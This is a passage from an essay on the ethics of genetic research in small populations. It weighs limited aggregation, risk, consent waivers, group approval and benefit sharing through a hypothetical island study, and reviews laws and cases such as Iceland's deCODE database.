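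T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small gains, which Bourguignon and Mossé retell in *How to Count Sore Throats*. Jones has had an accident in a broadcasting station and is receiving agonising electric shocks. Someone can save him by turning off the power, but countless viewers would then miss the end of the World Cup final. With enough viewers, their combined enjoyment would exceed Jones's pain, yet it seems clear that we should save him. Scanlon explains this with contractualism, his theory that an action is right only if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. On this view, we should save Jones because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his.

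Scanlon didn't reject all adding. In a passage that Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, quotes, he allowed the numbers to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
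2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger ones for more.

In the broadcasting station case, Jones has the strongest claim. The viewers' claims fail at step 4, so they don't count toward the total at step 5. If the choice were between one death and many cases of paralysis, the claims to be spared paralysis would be relevant, and enough of them would outweigh the claim to be saved from death.

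Step 4 needs a test of which claims count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether we could put our own claim first if we had the weaker claim and cared about ourselves as much as morality permits. Someone facing paralysis may save themselves instead of a dying stranger, so their claim counts, but someone with a headache may not, so theirs doesn't. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, adds that the person with the headache has no good complaint if a rescuer saves the stranger's life, because that person would have had to do the same.

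Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, in which 64% thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students at one university or members of a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks, but it shows that the view is popular beyond the few philosophers who defend it in print.

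These theories concern whom to help. Tomlin points out that even if we should save many people instead of one, it doesn't follow that we may kill the one to save them. Limited aggregation therefore sets a minimum standard for research. If the patients' combined gains couldn't outweigh an islander's loss in a rescue, they can't justify imposing that loss. Even if they could, the researchers would still have to show that the benefit is great enough to override the islander's right.

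The debate also bears on whom to study. Suppose two islands are equally suitable, but one has a better ferry. Bourguignon and Mossé discuss a similar choice, in which a rescuer can save one life, or save a different life and also cure a sore throat. They explain that the rescuer should toss a coin, because choosing based on the sore throat would take away someone's 50% chance of living, which is too much to give up for a sore throat. Tossing a coin between the islands would give each resident an even chance of avoiding an expected loss of nine healthy days, and a more comfortable journey for the researchers is a poor reason to deny them that chance.

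### A problem with mixed groups

A real study might save some patients' lives and spare others a rash. In 2018, Joe Horton argued that limited aggregation fails when groups are mixed like this. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) explains the argument with hospital wards. Suppose four lost limbs are as bad as one death, two lost fingers are as bad as one lost limb, and no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death.

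A hospital can help Ward A, which has one dying patient, or Ward B, where 1,000 people are each about to lose a finger. It should help Ward A. Then 100 people who are each about to lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. Ward A gained more of these patients than Ward B, so the hospital should still help Ward A. But if the hospital compares the five limbs in Ward B with the death in Ward A, the limbs outweigh the death, so the fingers can now count. The 1,000 fingers then outweigh the 100 limbs, and the hospital would help Ward B instead.

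A theory can avoid that result, but Horton argued that it then faces another problem. In one example, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and in a separate choice, 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. The two choices are then combined, so the hospital can either prevent the death and the paraplegia or save the limbs and the fingers. To avoid the earlier problem, the theory must rank preventing the death and the paraplegia first, even though each was outweighed in its separate choice.

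Hart proposes comparing each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. In the combined case, the hospital would compare the limbs with the paraplegia. That would leave nothing to outweigh the death, so the fingers wouldn't count. Hart accepts that combining two losing groups can produce a winning one, and shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this. He argues that this is tolerable because claims affect each other's relevance, much as a DVD is worth less to someone who already owns the film on Blu-ray.

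This solves the worse of the theory's two problems, but the verdict could then depend on how reviewers group studies. A committee might approve two studies separately but reject them as a single programme. Hart proposes judging choices together only if one restricts the other. A committee would therefore have to check whether two studies depend on each other, since researchers could otherwise divide or combine them to get the verdict they wanted.

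Horton has also argued that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results when applied across several risky decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk. Wu traces it to principles about how choices over time should fit together, and rejects those principles.

### Four cases

The intrusion can be minor or grave, and each patient's gain can be small or large, which makes four cases. In each case, researchers use one person's record without permission. In a minor intrusion, they read the date of a hospital visit in a file without names. In a grave one, they publish the person's name and psychiatric diagnosis, and the person loses a marriage and a career as a result. The table gives the verdicts of someone who accepts both a threshold for rights and limited aggregation.

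| | Each patient gains an hour of relief from a cold | Each patient avoids death |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor intrusion** | Allowed if enough patients benefit | Allowed even for one patient |
| **Grave intrusion** | Forbidden however many benefit | Forbidden unless the study saves a great many lives |

When the intrusion is minor and each patient gains an hour, neither side has much at stake, so the patients' gains are relevant and can add up. The right still matters, because helping only a handful of people would not justify even this intrusion. When an equally minor intrusion would save a patient's life, the researchers don't need to add up gains, because one person's life is far more important than the date of another person's hospital visit.

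Gravely intruding on one person's privacy to give each of many patients an hour's relief resembles Jones's case. With 30 million patients, the hours add up to about 3,400 years of good health, so a utilitarian would favour ruining the person's life. Steuwer would let that person veto counting such small gains.

The hardest case combines a grave intrusion with life-saving gains. In a rescue, saving even one life would come before protecting someone's career and marriage. But here the researchers would be inflicting the loss on someone who hadn't agreed to it. A threshold theorist can allow this to save thousands of people and forbid it to save two, with no precise cutoff in between.

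Nozick's constraint, if absolute, would forbid the research in all four cases. Someone who simply balanced privacy against other interests could allow it in all four if there were enough patients.

Real intrusions are harder to classify, because a minor intrusion usually carries a small risk of a grave one. If 1,000 studies each had a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining someone's life, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Lazar gives an everyday example of the same problem. Driving to a shop for popcorn carries a tiny risk of killing someone, and if enough people do it, somebody will die. Most people still think such trips are permissible. If they are right, reviewers may approve many low-risk studies for modest benefits, even though they can expect one to go badly wrong eventually.

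### Prospects and outcomes on the island

For the island study, the verdict of limited aggregation depends on when reviewers make the comparison. An ex ante comparison looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. An ex post comparison looks at what people end up with. In the high case, the figures are:

| | Islander's loss | Patient's gain | Loss compared with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
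| **Ex ante** | 0.025 QALY (9 days) | 0.0006 QALY (5 hours) | 42 times |
| **Ex post** | 0.3 QALY (110 days) | 0.15 QALY (55 days) | 2 times |

The ex ante figures are averages over all possible outcomes. The ex post figures are for an islander who suffers both exposure and stigma, and for a patient whose treatment succeeds.

The ex ante comparison favours the islanders, who clearly have the stronger individual claims. On Voorhoeve's test, we would ask whether a patient could insist on five hours of good health when a stranger would lose nine days. If not, the gains of all 30 million patients don't count, and the study should not go ahead. Someone could dispute excluding those gains, because five hours is much closer to nine days than a headache is to a death, and the test doesn't supply a cut-off.

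In the ex post comparison, a patient would have to give up 55 days to spare an islander 110. Few people would think a patient was obliged to do that, so the patients' gains are relevant and can be added together. The number of patients then determines the result, which is the same as the utilitarian one.

In the low case, however, a successful treatment would give each patient only nine days, about a twelfth of what the worst-affected islander would lose, and a patient's expected gain is half a minute. A limited aggregationist could therefore reject the study even on an ex post comparison, although the utilitarian total is positive.

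*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives a strong objection to relying on prospects. Suppose we can either save Ted, who will otherwise certainly die, or prevent the deaths of 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on a simple ex ante view, we should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis considers this clearly false, and Lazar reaches the same conclusion about a similar case.

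Ex post views, which look at outcomes, have problems too. In another of Francis's examples, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious disease but give each a one-in-a-million risk of death. The vaccine is a good bet for every child, yet an ex post view appears to forbid it, because about 100 children will die and the disease isn't fatal. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, and thinks the deeper flaw in ex post views is that they fail to respect the separateness of persons.

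If the island study succeeds, it helps all 30 million patients, but its chance of success is only one in 250. If the risks of exposure and stigma are independent from one islander to another, there is a 78% chance that at least one islander suffers both. Francis notes that many ex post views treat everyone's claims as small when there is only a small chance that anyone will suffer the harm. Such a view would reduce the patients' 55 days back to about five hours but keep most of the islander's 110 days. The ex post comparison therefore helps the patients only if reviewers first decide which gains are relevant by their size and then account for probability.

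Francis argues that a small risk of death to many people can outweigh the certain death of a few. In the paper's opening example, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. The standard ex ante and ex post views both favour saving the Texans. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, because a small risk of death should still count against a certain death, and the expected number of deaths among them is 800.

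Lazar combines the approaches by comparing one side's prospects with the other side's outcomes, discounted by their probability, to decide how much risk someone must accept to improve the expected result for others. In the high case, an islander would accept an expected loss of nine days so that others could gain an expected 18,000 years of good health. A patient would give up an expected five hours to spare the islanders an expected 7.5 years. If both sacrifices are obligatory, neither side's claim blocks the other's, and Lazar's principle favors the larger total, which supports the study.

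In the low case, the islander would accept the same nine days for an expected total of 30 years, spread over 30 million people. It is much less clear that anyone owes this sacrifice. If the islanders don't owe it, they have claims and the patients have none, so the study is not justified.

Other theorists disagree about which people and risks should count. Suikkanen would consider both the harms that occur and the risks that people live under. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares shooting at someone with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded and destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The chance of a death is the same, but Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty.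 This argument could give the islanders priority over the future victims of a disease that may never appear, but not over patients who are already sick.

Francis and Lazar make a good case against dismissing the patients merely because each expects to gain only five hours. So limited aggregation, which could be raised as an objection on behalf of all 300 islanders, probably doesn't rule out the study in the high case. The 60 who refused have a further objection.

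### Research without consent

Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016), in *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, argue that researchers may go ahead without consent if obtaining it is impracticable and one of two conditions holds. Either the research infringes no right of the participants, or it infringes a right only in a minor way and its expected social value outweighs the infringement.

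The main difficulty with the 60 refusers is the condition that asking for consent be "impracticable". Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* and found that people interpret this condition differently. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* mentions people who have died, moved away or failed to answer calls and letters. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a summary of guidelines, says that mere inconvenience is not enough. None of this describes the refusers, because the researchers asked them and got an answer.

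The researchers might reply that it was practicable to ask for consent but not to get it. They could have a sound scientific reason for wanting the refusers' records. If 30 of the 60 refusers and 60 of the 240 volunteers are sick, a study of the volunteers alone would find a disease rate of 25% when the true rate is 30%. *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* lists damage to the validity of results among the reasons people give for waiving consent.

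O'Neil shows what is wrong with this reply by distinguishing two reasons for skipping consent. One is that contacting everyone would take so much time and money that the study would no longer be worthwhile, which doesn't assume that anyone would refuse. The other is that researchers expect too many people to refuse, or the wrong mix of people to agree. O'Neil calls the second justification "highly questionable" because the expected refusals are the reason for not asking. Some emergency research does proceed on this basis, but those patients, unlike the islanders, have not actually refused. If a refusal made consent impracticable, people would have a right to refuse only when nobody objected to their refusing.

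So neither ground permits the researchers to open the refusers' records. Opening them would infringe a right, and consent was not impracticable unless refusal itself counts as making it so, in which case no refusal would be binding. The same reasoning counts against reconstructing a refuser's genome from relatives' data, but people who see no right at stake there will find it less convincing.

Studying only the 240 volunteers doesn't need a waiver, since everyone whose data the researchers use has agreed. The people who refused may still lose some privacy through what their relatives reveal. But that loss doesn't entitle them to forbid the study unless they have a right to control their relatives' information. They can fairly ask the researchers not to reconstruct their genomes or publish family trees that make them easy to identify.

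Someone who still wanted the 60 records would have to argue openly that the benefit overrides the refusers' right. If the extra records added a quarter to the expected benefit, as assumed earlier, the chance of a treatment in the high case would rise from one in 250 to one in 200. But studying the volunteers alone offers four-fifths of that expected benefit, and each patient's expected gain from the extra records is about 80 minutes. If a gain this small were enough to override the right, the right would protect refusers very little. The argument for overriding the refusal would be much stronger if the records were the only way to stop a deadly epidemic.

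### Whether people have a duty to contribute

Perhaps the refusers ought to have agreed. Most people think that someone who can save a drowning child by getting their clothes wet must do so. Philosophers call this a duty of easy rescue, and *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* applies it to medical records. The philosopher John Harris argued in 2005 that people have a moral duty to support research. He based this on the duty to help those in need and on fairness, since almost everyone benefits from research that other people took part in.

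The island's numbers support such a duty more than one might expect. A refuser's expected loss from the study is at most nine healthy days, but most of that comes from stigma, which will affect the refuser whether or not they join. Joining adds only the loss from exposure, which is at most 1.8 days on average. The 60 refusers' records would add 4,500 QALYs in the high case, or 75 per refuser. Even in the low case, each refuser would add an expected 46 days of good health to other people's lives.

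But there are two reasons for doubt that these averages don't show. First, the refuser would have a 5% chance of losing 36 healthy days, which is worse than getting wet clothes. Second, the rescuer at the pond can see that the child needs help and will probably survive if rescued, while a refuser has at best a one-in-1,000 chance of being one of 60 people whose records together make the difference. The argument from fairness also has limits, because people can support research in other ways, such as paying taxes or joining a study that worries them less.

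The people who refuse may have reasons that aren't reflected in the figures. One may have a child whose family is wrong about who the father is. Another may have seen an earlier study damage the island. Reviewers can't tell whether a refusal is selfish without asking about what the person wants to keep private.

A person may have a moral duty that others have no right to enforce. People ought to keep promises to their friends, but the police shouldn't make them. But governments do enforce some duties to help. They collect taxes and require people to serve on juries, and France and Germany punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could easily do so. A defender of compulsory data sharing could argue that handing over a medical record is less of a burden than jury service.

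The comparison works best for a rule that covers everyone. If a country required all its residents to share records for research, each would bear a small burden and could expect to benefit from the others' records. Compelling the 60 refusers would burden a few people because of their ancestry, while most of the benefit went to other people. The refusers would also be much easier to identify than the residents of a large country, so the same law would harm them more.

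*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* accepts a duty to contribute but still calls for consent when a project carries more than minimal risk, unless obtaining consent is not practicable and the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. It would forbid research that carries a significant possibility of grievous harm, except in an overriding national or international emergency. It gives the example of a study of harassment victims, whose attackers could find them if their addresses leaked.

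A 5% chance of losing more than a month of good health is hard to call minimal. So even on this view, the researchers would have to ask the 60 refusers and accept their answer. The researchers could still try to persuade them by offering better protection, a say in how the data is used later, or a clinic for the island.

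## Who may decide, and under what rules

An ethics committee may agree that researchers should accept the 60 refusals, but it also has to apply its country's law. Most such laws require some balance between a study's risks and benefits, but they differ on whose harm a committee counts and whether a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal.

### The United States

The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies conduct or pay for. Under HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an ethics board may approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board should not count possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks. The rule does not similarly exclude long-range benefits, so a board could make the uneven comparison Meeder and Doerr describe, weighing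 benefits to society against risks to individuals alone.

On a strict reading, the board would count only the 1.2 QALYs that the 240 volunteers can expect to lose through exposure, out of a total of 7.5. It would exclude stigma as a long-range effect, and it would exclude harm to the 60 refusers because they aren't subjects. If the board treated stigma as an ordinary risk to the volunteers, it would count 6 QALYs.

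*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, found that the regulations mostly don't address people outside a study. It recommended that review boards try to reduce risks to these people, such as stigma from a study's results, when the risks are more than minimal. Boards don't have to follow this advice, so two boards could still count very different harms for the same study.

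A separate health privacy rule, usually called HIPAA, covers the records that hospitals and insurers hold. A board can waive a patient's authorisation if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without both the waiver and the records. An earlier version also required the privacy risk to be reasonable in relation to the importance of the knowledge. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's compilation of the rule and official commentary, explains that the department removed this condition in 2002 because commenters found it redundant. The value of the research is therefore not part of the waiver test, which sets the same limit on privacy risk for a trivial study as for a life-saving one.

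### Australia

Australia has a more explicit balancing test. The National Health and Medical Research Council's *Guidelines approved under Section 95A of the Privacy Act 1988* (2024) allow a committee to approve the use of health information without consent only if the public interest in the research "substantially" outweighs the public interest in privacy. The guidelines put no number on "substantially". A benefit 2,400 times the harm would surely qualify, but committees could disagree about the island's low case, where the benefit is four times the harm.

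The guidelines list matters for the committee to consider, including the cost of not doing the research. These matters include benefits to the groups people belong to, but harm only to the individual whose information the researchers use. NHMRC's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), which committees also apply, fills this gap by counting harm to communities and to relatives who take no part in the research.

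The National Statement also bars a committee from waiving consent if the committee has reason to think that people would have refused, and 60 people on the island have refused. The research must also be low risk, meaning that nobody faces anything worse than discomfort. The island study fails that condition too, because stigma and discrimination count as harm.

One Australian ethics committee treats group harm as a reason for closer review of all research involving Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Its *AHMRC Ethics Committee Position on Risk and Review Requirements* (2025) does not classify any such research as low risk. Taken literally, that would also rule out waiving consent for this research, although the position mainly concerns which studies need full review.

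*Reversing the 'Quasi-tribunal' Role of Human Research Ethics Committees* (Eckstein et al., 2023) describes how committees that began as a form of peer review have come to act almost like tribunals, especially when they weigh the public interest against privacy. A real tribunal would normally hear from both sides. On the island, the researchers would submit a detailed proposal, while the refusers might not know that a committee was considering their records. Even if the committee approved, the island's clinic could decline to release the records, because the Section 95A guidelines leave that decision to the organisation that holds the health information.

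### Europe and the international codes

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is one of several grounds for using health or genetic data. National law can allow research without consent if the use is proportionate and the researchers apply safeguards. People can object for reasons specific to their situation, but not when the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

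The regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it matters a lot whether a record without a name from a tiny island counts as anonymous. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, opened a consultation on its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). At the same meeting, it created a team to speed up separate guidelines on anonymisation (EDPB, 2026).

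A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, will let researchers apply for access to health records across the EU. Most of its research provisions apply from 2029, and those on genomic data from 2031. People can opt out at any time without giving reasons, according to a European Parliament summary. But according to the Council of the EU's description of the text negotiated in 2024, member states may make exceptions for research that public bodies do for important reasons of public interest, provided the exceptions are proportionate.

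The law also bars recipients of the data from using them to decide on job offers or to exclude anyone from insurance. This addresses one source of group harm, but the ban wouldn't apply to an employer who reads the island's disease rate in a journal, because that employer hasn't received any health records.

Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, the importance of a study's objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants, and the search for knowledge may never take precedence over their rights and interests. The 2016 international guidelines allow a waiver of consent only if the research would be impracticable without it, has important social value and poses minimal risk. SACHRP cites both codes as recognising duties to communities.

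| Rule | Balance it requires | Group harm | Can benefit outweigh a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Risks to subjects reasonable in relation to benefits and knowledge | No explicit duty to count it | Never after a refusal of broad consent; otherwise only through a waiver |
| US health privacy rule | None for a waiver; privacy risk must be minimal | Not counted | No, since benefit plays no part |
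| Australia | Public interest in research substantially outweighs privacy | Counted | No |
| EU data protection law | Research use proportionate to its aim | Counted only indirectly | Yes, for some public-interest tasks |
| European Health Data Space | Exceptions to the opt-out proportionate | Some harmful uses banned | Yes, if national law allows it |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Importance of the objective outweighs risks to participants | Counted | No |
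| 2016 international guidelines | Social value justifies the risks | Counted | Not under the waiver conditions |

### The 60 refusers under two of these rules

Under the Common Rule, whether the researchers may open the 60 refusers' records depends on what those people refused. If the researchers had asked them for broad consent, which covers storing identifiable data for future studies, no review board could waive consent for those uses, however valuable the research.

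If people refused only the disease study, a board could still consider a waiver if it found that the risk was minimal, that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver wouldn't adversely affect anyone's rights or welfare. The board should deny the waiver because the refusers' risk is more than minimal and the researchers could still study the volunteers. Oddly, refusing one specific study gives people weaker protection than refusing an open-ended request.

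The Common Rule also covers reconstructing a refuser's genome from relatives' data. Its definition of a human subject includes any living person about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, so the reconstruction would make the refuser a subject who hasn't consented. Asking participants about their relatives can also make those relatives subjects. In a twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University, a father opened a survey addressed to his adult daughter and found questions about whether he had suffered from depression or had abnormal genitals. He complained, and in 2000 federal officials suspended research at the university after finding wider problems there.

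The rule is weakest for records without names. If researchers can't readily tell whose records they have, the people in them aren't subjects and nobody needs their consent. A hospital could therefore remove the names of the 60 who refused and pass on the rest of their records. With only 300 islanders, the researchers could probably identify many of the 60 anyway, so a careful board would reject this. But its decision depends on how it interprets "readily".

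Under the European Health Data Space, the people who refused would have to use the national opt-out system rather than just tell the researchers "no". TEHDAS2's *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026) is meant to help governments set up these systems. *European Health Data Space and the GDPR*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the choice is reversible.

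If the country had passed an exception for important research, a public university running the study could ask the national access body to override even an opt-out. The body should still refuse, because the volunteers alone provide four-fifths of the expected benefit and overriding 60 people for the rest looks disproportionate. But that decision depends on weighing the benefit against the intrusion, so the body could approve a stronger study. In the United States, only a public health authority investigating something like an outbreak could avoid the bar, because the Common Rule doesn't treat such surveillance as research.

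### Why individual consent falls short

An islander who joins the study can accept their own share of the risk of stigma, but can't accept it for the other 299 islanders. The volunteers' genomes also reveal information about their relatives, whether or not the relatives agree.

*A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* compares this with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which 270,000 Facebook users agreed to share their data and exposed 87 million people, about 320 for each person who agreed. Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the idea of contextual integrity, calls this the "tyranny of the minority". On the island, the majority exposes the minority, but the problem is the same because each volunteer decides partly for other people. Even a consent form that informed volunteers perfectly wouldn't change that.

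Requiring everyone's agreement would give each islander a veto. The alternative is to let an institution decide for the whole population, as Iceland's parliament tried to do.

### Iceland

In December 1998, Iceland's parliament passed a law that let the government license a private company to build a database of the whole country's health records. Iceland then had about 270,000 people. The licence went to deCODE genetics, which the neurologist Kári Stefánsson had co-founded in 1996 and which had lobbied for the law. The company planned to link the records with genealogies and DNA. The Swiss drug company Roche had already agreed to pay deCODE up to $200 million for research on 12 diseases, and had promised Icelanders free access to any medicines that resulted.

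The company needed people's consent to take their DNA, but the law presumed consent for their health records unless they opted out. About 20,000 people, or 7% of the population, opted out. Anyone who waited until their records were in the database could stop further additions but couldn't have the existing data removed. Supporters could say that the plan had more legitimacy than a committee's private decision because an elected parliament had debated it in public. Critics, including many doctors, objected that a majority had given a company access to what patients had told their doctors in confidence.

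Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir asked the authorities to keep her late father's records out of the database. They refused, and she sued. In November 2003, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It held that she couldn't opt out on her father's behalf, but that she had her own interest in keeping his records out because they could reveal hereditary traits she might share. The court also found that the law didn't do enough to ensure that people in the database couldn't be identified.

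The ruling supports the idea that relatives have a stake in each other's records, but it is weaker support for an islander who wants to stop a cousin from joining a study. Guðmundsdóttir's father had died without consenting, so protecting her didn't override any choice of his. Blocking the cousin would override the choice of a living person who wants to take part.

Nobody ever built the database. deCODE recruited volunteers instead, and more than half of Iceland's adults eventually gave DNA. The company made many genetic discoveries. It went bankrupt in 2009 but recovered, and the American company Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million. Its success with volunteers suggests that much of the research did not need presumed consent, so the original plan would have had trouble passing the necessity test.

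But by combining volunteers' DNA with Iceland's genealogies, deCODE could also estimate the genes of people who had never given a sample. In 2013, the country's data protection authority refused to let it link such estimates for about 280,000 people to hospital records without their consent.

deCODE could also estimate who carried a mutation in the gene *BRCA2* that greatly raises the risk of cancer. Stefánsson wanted to warn the carriers, roughly 2,000 people, because some could have had preventive surgery. Officials hesitated, since people may also have a right not to know. In 2018, the company opened a website where Icelanders could ask for their result.

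That compromise protects people who don't want to know, but it misses carriers who never think to ask. It also complicates the case of the 60 refusers, because an inference made without their permission could save one of their lives. Before the study begins, the island's researchers could reduce the problem by asking everyone, including the refusers, whether they would want a warning.

### Approval by the group

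Some groups already have the authority to approve or reject research. The Common Rule does not override tribal laws that give people additional protection, and the Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002. Indigenous data governance extends this authority to how data are used after collection. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). A council that follows them might decide who can reuse samples and whether a paper may name the community.

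The case for group approval is that the whole group bears the risk. If a finding could weaken the island's claim to its fishing grounds, the council is better placed than any volunteer to accept that risk. A council can also negotiate terms that no individual could obtain, and enforce them years later. If the Havasupai had controlled their samples, they could have prevented the later studies.

The first objection is that an island council may not speak for the whole group. It may represent the richest families, or be out of touch with people who have the disease. The 90 sick islanders are a minority, and healthy councillors might care more about tourism than about a cure. The National Statement advises researchers to engage with "all properly interested parties", including families and elders as well as formal bodies. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when these parties disagree.

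A veto can also stop willing members from taking part. On a council of seven, four people could overrule 240 willing islanders. Defenders of the veto can reply that the 240 would be exposing the other 60. That risk gives the council a reason to limit research on the island, but it doesn't give the council ownership of its members' genomes.

The council could reasonably decide whether researchers may recruit on the island, use its shared records and publish its name. An islander could still join a large national study that didn't report results for the island. The council's approval would not replace individual consent, so any of the 60 could refuse even if the council voted yes. This arrangement works less well when a national study needs the islanders because of their ancestry.

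A community council that can block a paper can prevent a damaging headline, but it can also hide a result that doctors need or make the published evidence look more favourable than it is. A right to comment before publication would give the community a say without letting it suppress findings.

Many small populations have no leaders. Families who share a rare gene may live in ten different countries and have never met. A patients' association can advise researchers, but it speaks mainly for people who chose to join. The Hogan twins are a group of only two, and both would have to agree to any study of their shared experience, because it could not include one without the other.

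### An Alaska Native deliberation

Researchers can also ask a sample of ordinary members to discuss a question at length. Hiratsuka, Beans and colleagues (2020) did this in Anchorage in January 2019 for *An Alaska Native community’s views on genetic research*. They worked with Southcentral Foundation, a tribal health organisation that serves more than 65,000 Alaska Native and American Indian people. The foundation's leaders chose the topic.

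The researchers tried to recruit 30 patients in a clinic lobby, and 19 took part, each receiving $300 in gift cards. Over a day and a half, the participants heard a presentation on genetics and discussed hypothetical cases in small groups before reporting back to everyone. They listed their concerns on flip charts and picked their top two. They answered the same 18-question poll three times so the researchers could see whether their views changed.

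Participants mostly described the benefits of genetic research as benefits to individuals, such as knowing their own risks and taking steps to improve their health. When they talked about the community as a whole, they focused more on harm, including past trauma and damage to shared environments. They also worried about privacy in a health system where, as one put it, "we all know people here at the hospital". If other communities share these views, researchers who promise benefits only to individuals will not address the community's main worries.

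In the first poll, nine of the 19 participants were unsure whether the foundation should pay for genetic tests if that left less money for other health programmes. By the end, 11 were in favour. Fifteen thought it was important for people to know their results even if they didn't know what the results meant. Thirteen agreed that the discussion had changed some of their opinions, which suggests a quick survey would have recorded views that people hadn't yet thought through.

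The participants weren't a random sample, and people who agree to spend two days discussing genetics at their clinic may trust the clinic more than others do. A single observer judged the quality of the discussion. The foundation's research committees and board approved the paper, which describes the event favourably, before the researchers submitted it to a journal.

The deliberation was advice to the foundation's leaders, and nobody treated it as permission. A similar event on the island could show the council what people fear and which protections they value, but it couldn't authorise the study, because 19 people have no more right than 240 to accept a risk for everyone else.

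### What researchers owe in return

In 1998, a team from Baylor College of Medicine in Texas travelled to Grand Falls-Windsor, a town in Newfoundland, to study an inherited heart disease that can cause sudden death. The team collected blood, family histories and heart tests, then left within days. Some participants complained that the researchers had rushed or skipped the consent process, or had made them feel they might die if they didn't take part. They also complained that they never received their results. The team didn't share the test records with the participants' doctors. People began calling the researchers the "Texas Vampires".

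A Baylor official blamed poor communication and pointed out that regulations didn't require the team to release the information, but said the team planned to. That year, the team published the approximate location of a gene for the disease. The families had helped produce this finding but still didn't know which of them were at risk. The outcry led Newfoundland to create its own authority to review health research.

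The results mattered because doctors could act on them. Kathy Hodgkinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that none of the high-risk Newfoundland men given an implanted defibrillator died in the next five years, compared with 28% of similar men without one. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the difference is large. Returning a result that could prevent a death is closer to a duty of rescue than to a reward for taking part. A preliminary research finding may need a second test before it is returned, so researchers should arrange for testing and follow-up care before they collect anything.

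Sharing revenue is a newer idea. Variant Bio, a Seattle company, looks for drug targets in the DNA of historically isolated populations. According to Medical Brief's *US drug company shares profits with indigenous gene-donors*, the company spends up to 10% of a project's budget on community programmes, and has promised communities 4% of its revenue and 4% of its equity if it is sold or goes public. It also shares its findings with communities. In French Polynesia, it found that local people didn't have a raised risk of a fatal reaction to a gout drug, which encouraged wider access to the drug.

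In 2024, Variant announced a $50 million collaboration with the drug company Novo Nordisk. If all of that counts as revenue, the communities' share would be $2 million, across nine countries or territories. A share of revenue is safer for them than a share of profit, because a young company may have sales for years without making a profit.

For the island, the timing of the payment matters more than the percentage. At the earlier figure of $20,000 per QALY, the islanders' expected loss of 7.5 QALYs is worth $150,000. In the high case, with a one-in-250 chance of a treatment, a successful treatment would have to earn about $940 million for a 4% share to match that loss on average. In the low case, it would have to earn about $94 billion. By contrast, spending 10% of a $3 million study budget on the island would provide $300,000 whether or not the research succeeded.

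### Whether payment can justify an intrusion

Payment can make a study acceptable to someone who is free to turn it down. An islander might decide that $1,000 and a better clinic are worth a 5% chance of exposure. But a large sum can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and the National Statement treats such inducements as unacceptable. A poor island that can get a clinic only by agreeing to the study isn't in a good position to refuse.

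The 60 people who refused have not agreed to any price. If the researchers read their records anyway and then sent each of them $1,000, the money might make up for some of the harm, but it wouldn't show that the researchers were entitled to read the records.

Compensation alone doesn't justify using people's records after they refuse. A defender of compulsory data use could point out that governments take land for roads and pay owners who may have refused to sell, but the public need for the road justifies taking the land, and the payment keeps the owner from bearing the loss alone. Likewise, the benefit of using the records must be great enough to override a refusal, as it might be in a deadly epidemic, and the researchers would then owe compensation as well.

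Utilitarians have more reason to think compensation can justify a study, because a good enough clinic would turn the island's expected loss into a gain. Even then, the researchers should open the clinic to the 60 who decline to take part, because they bear the stigma too and, under the National Statement, should suffer no disadvantage for declining.

### What a written decision should record

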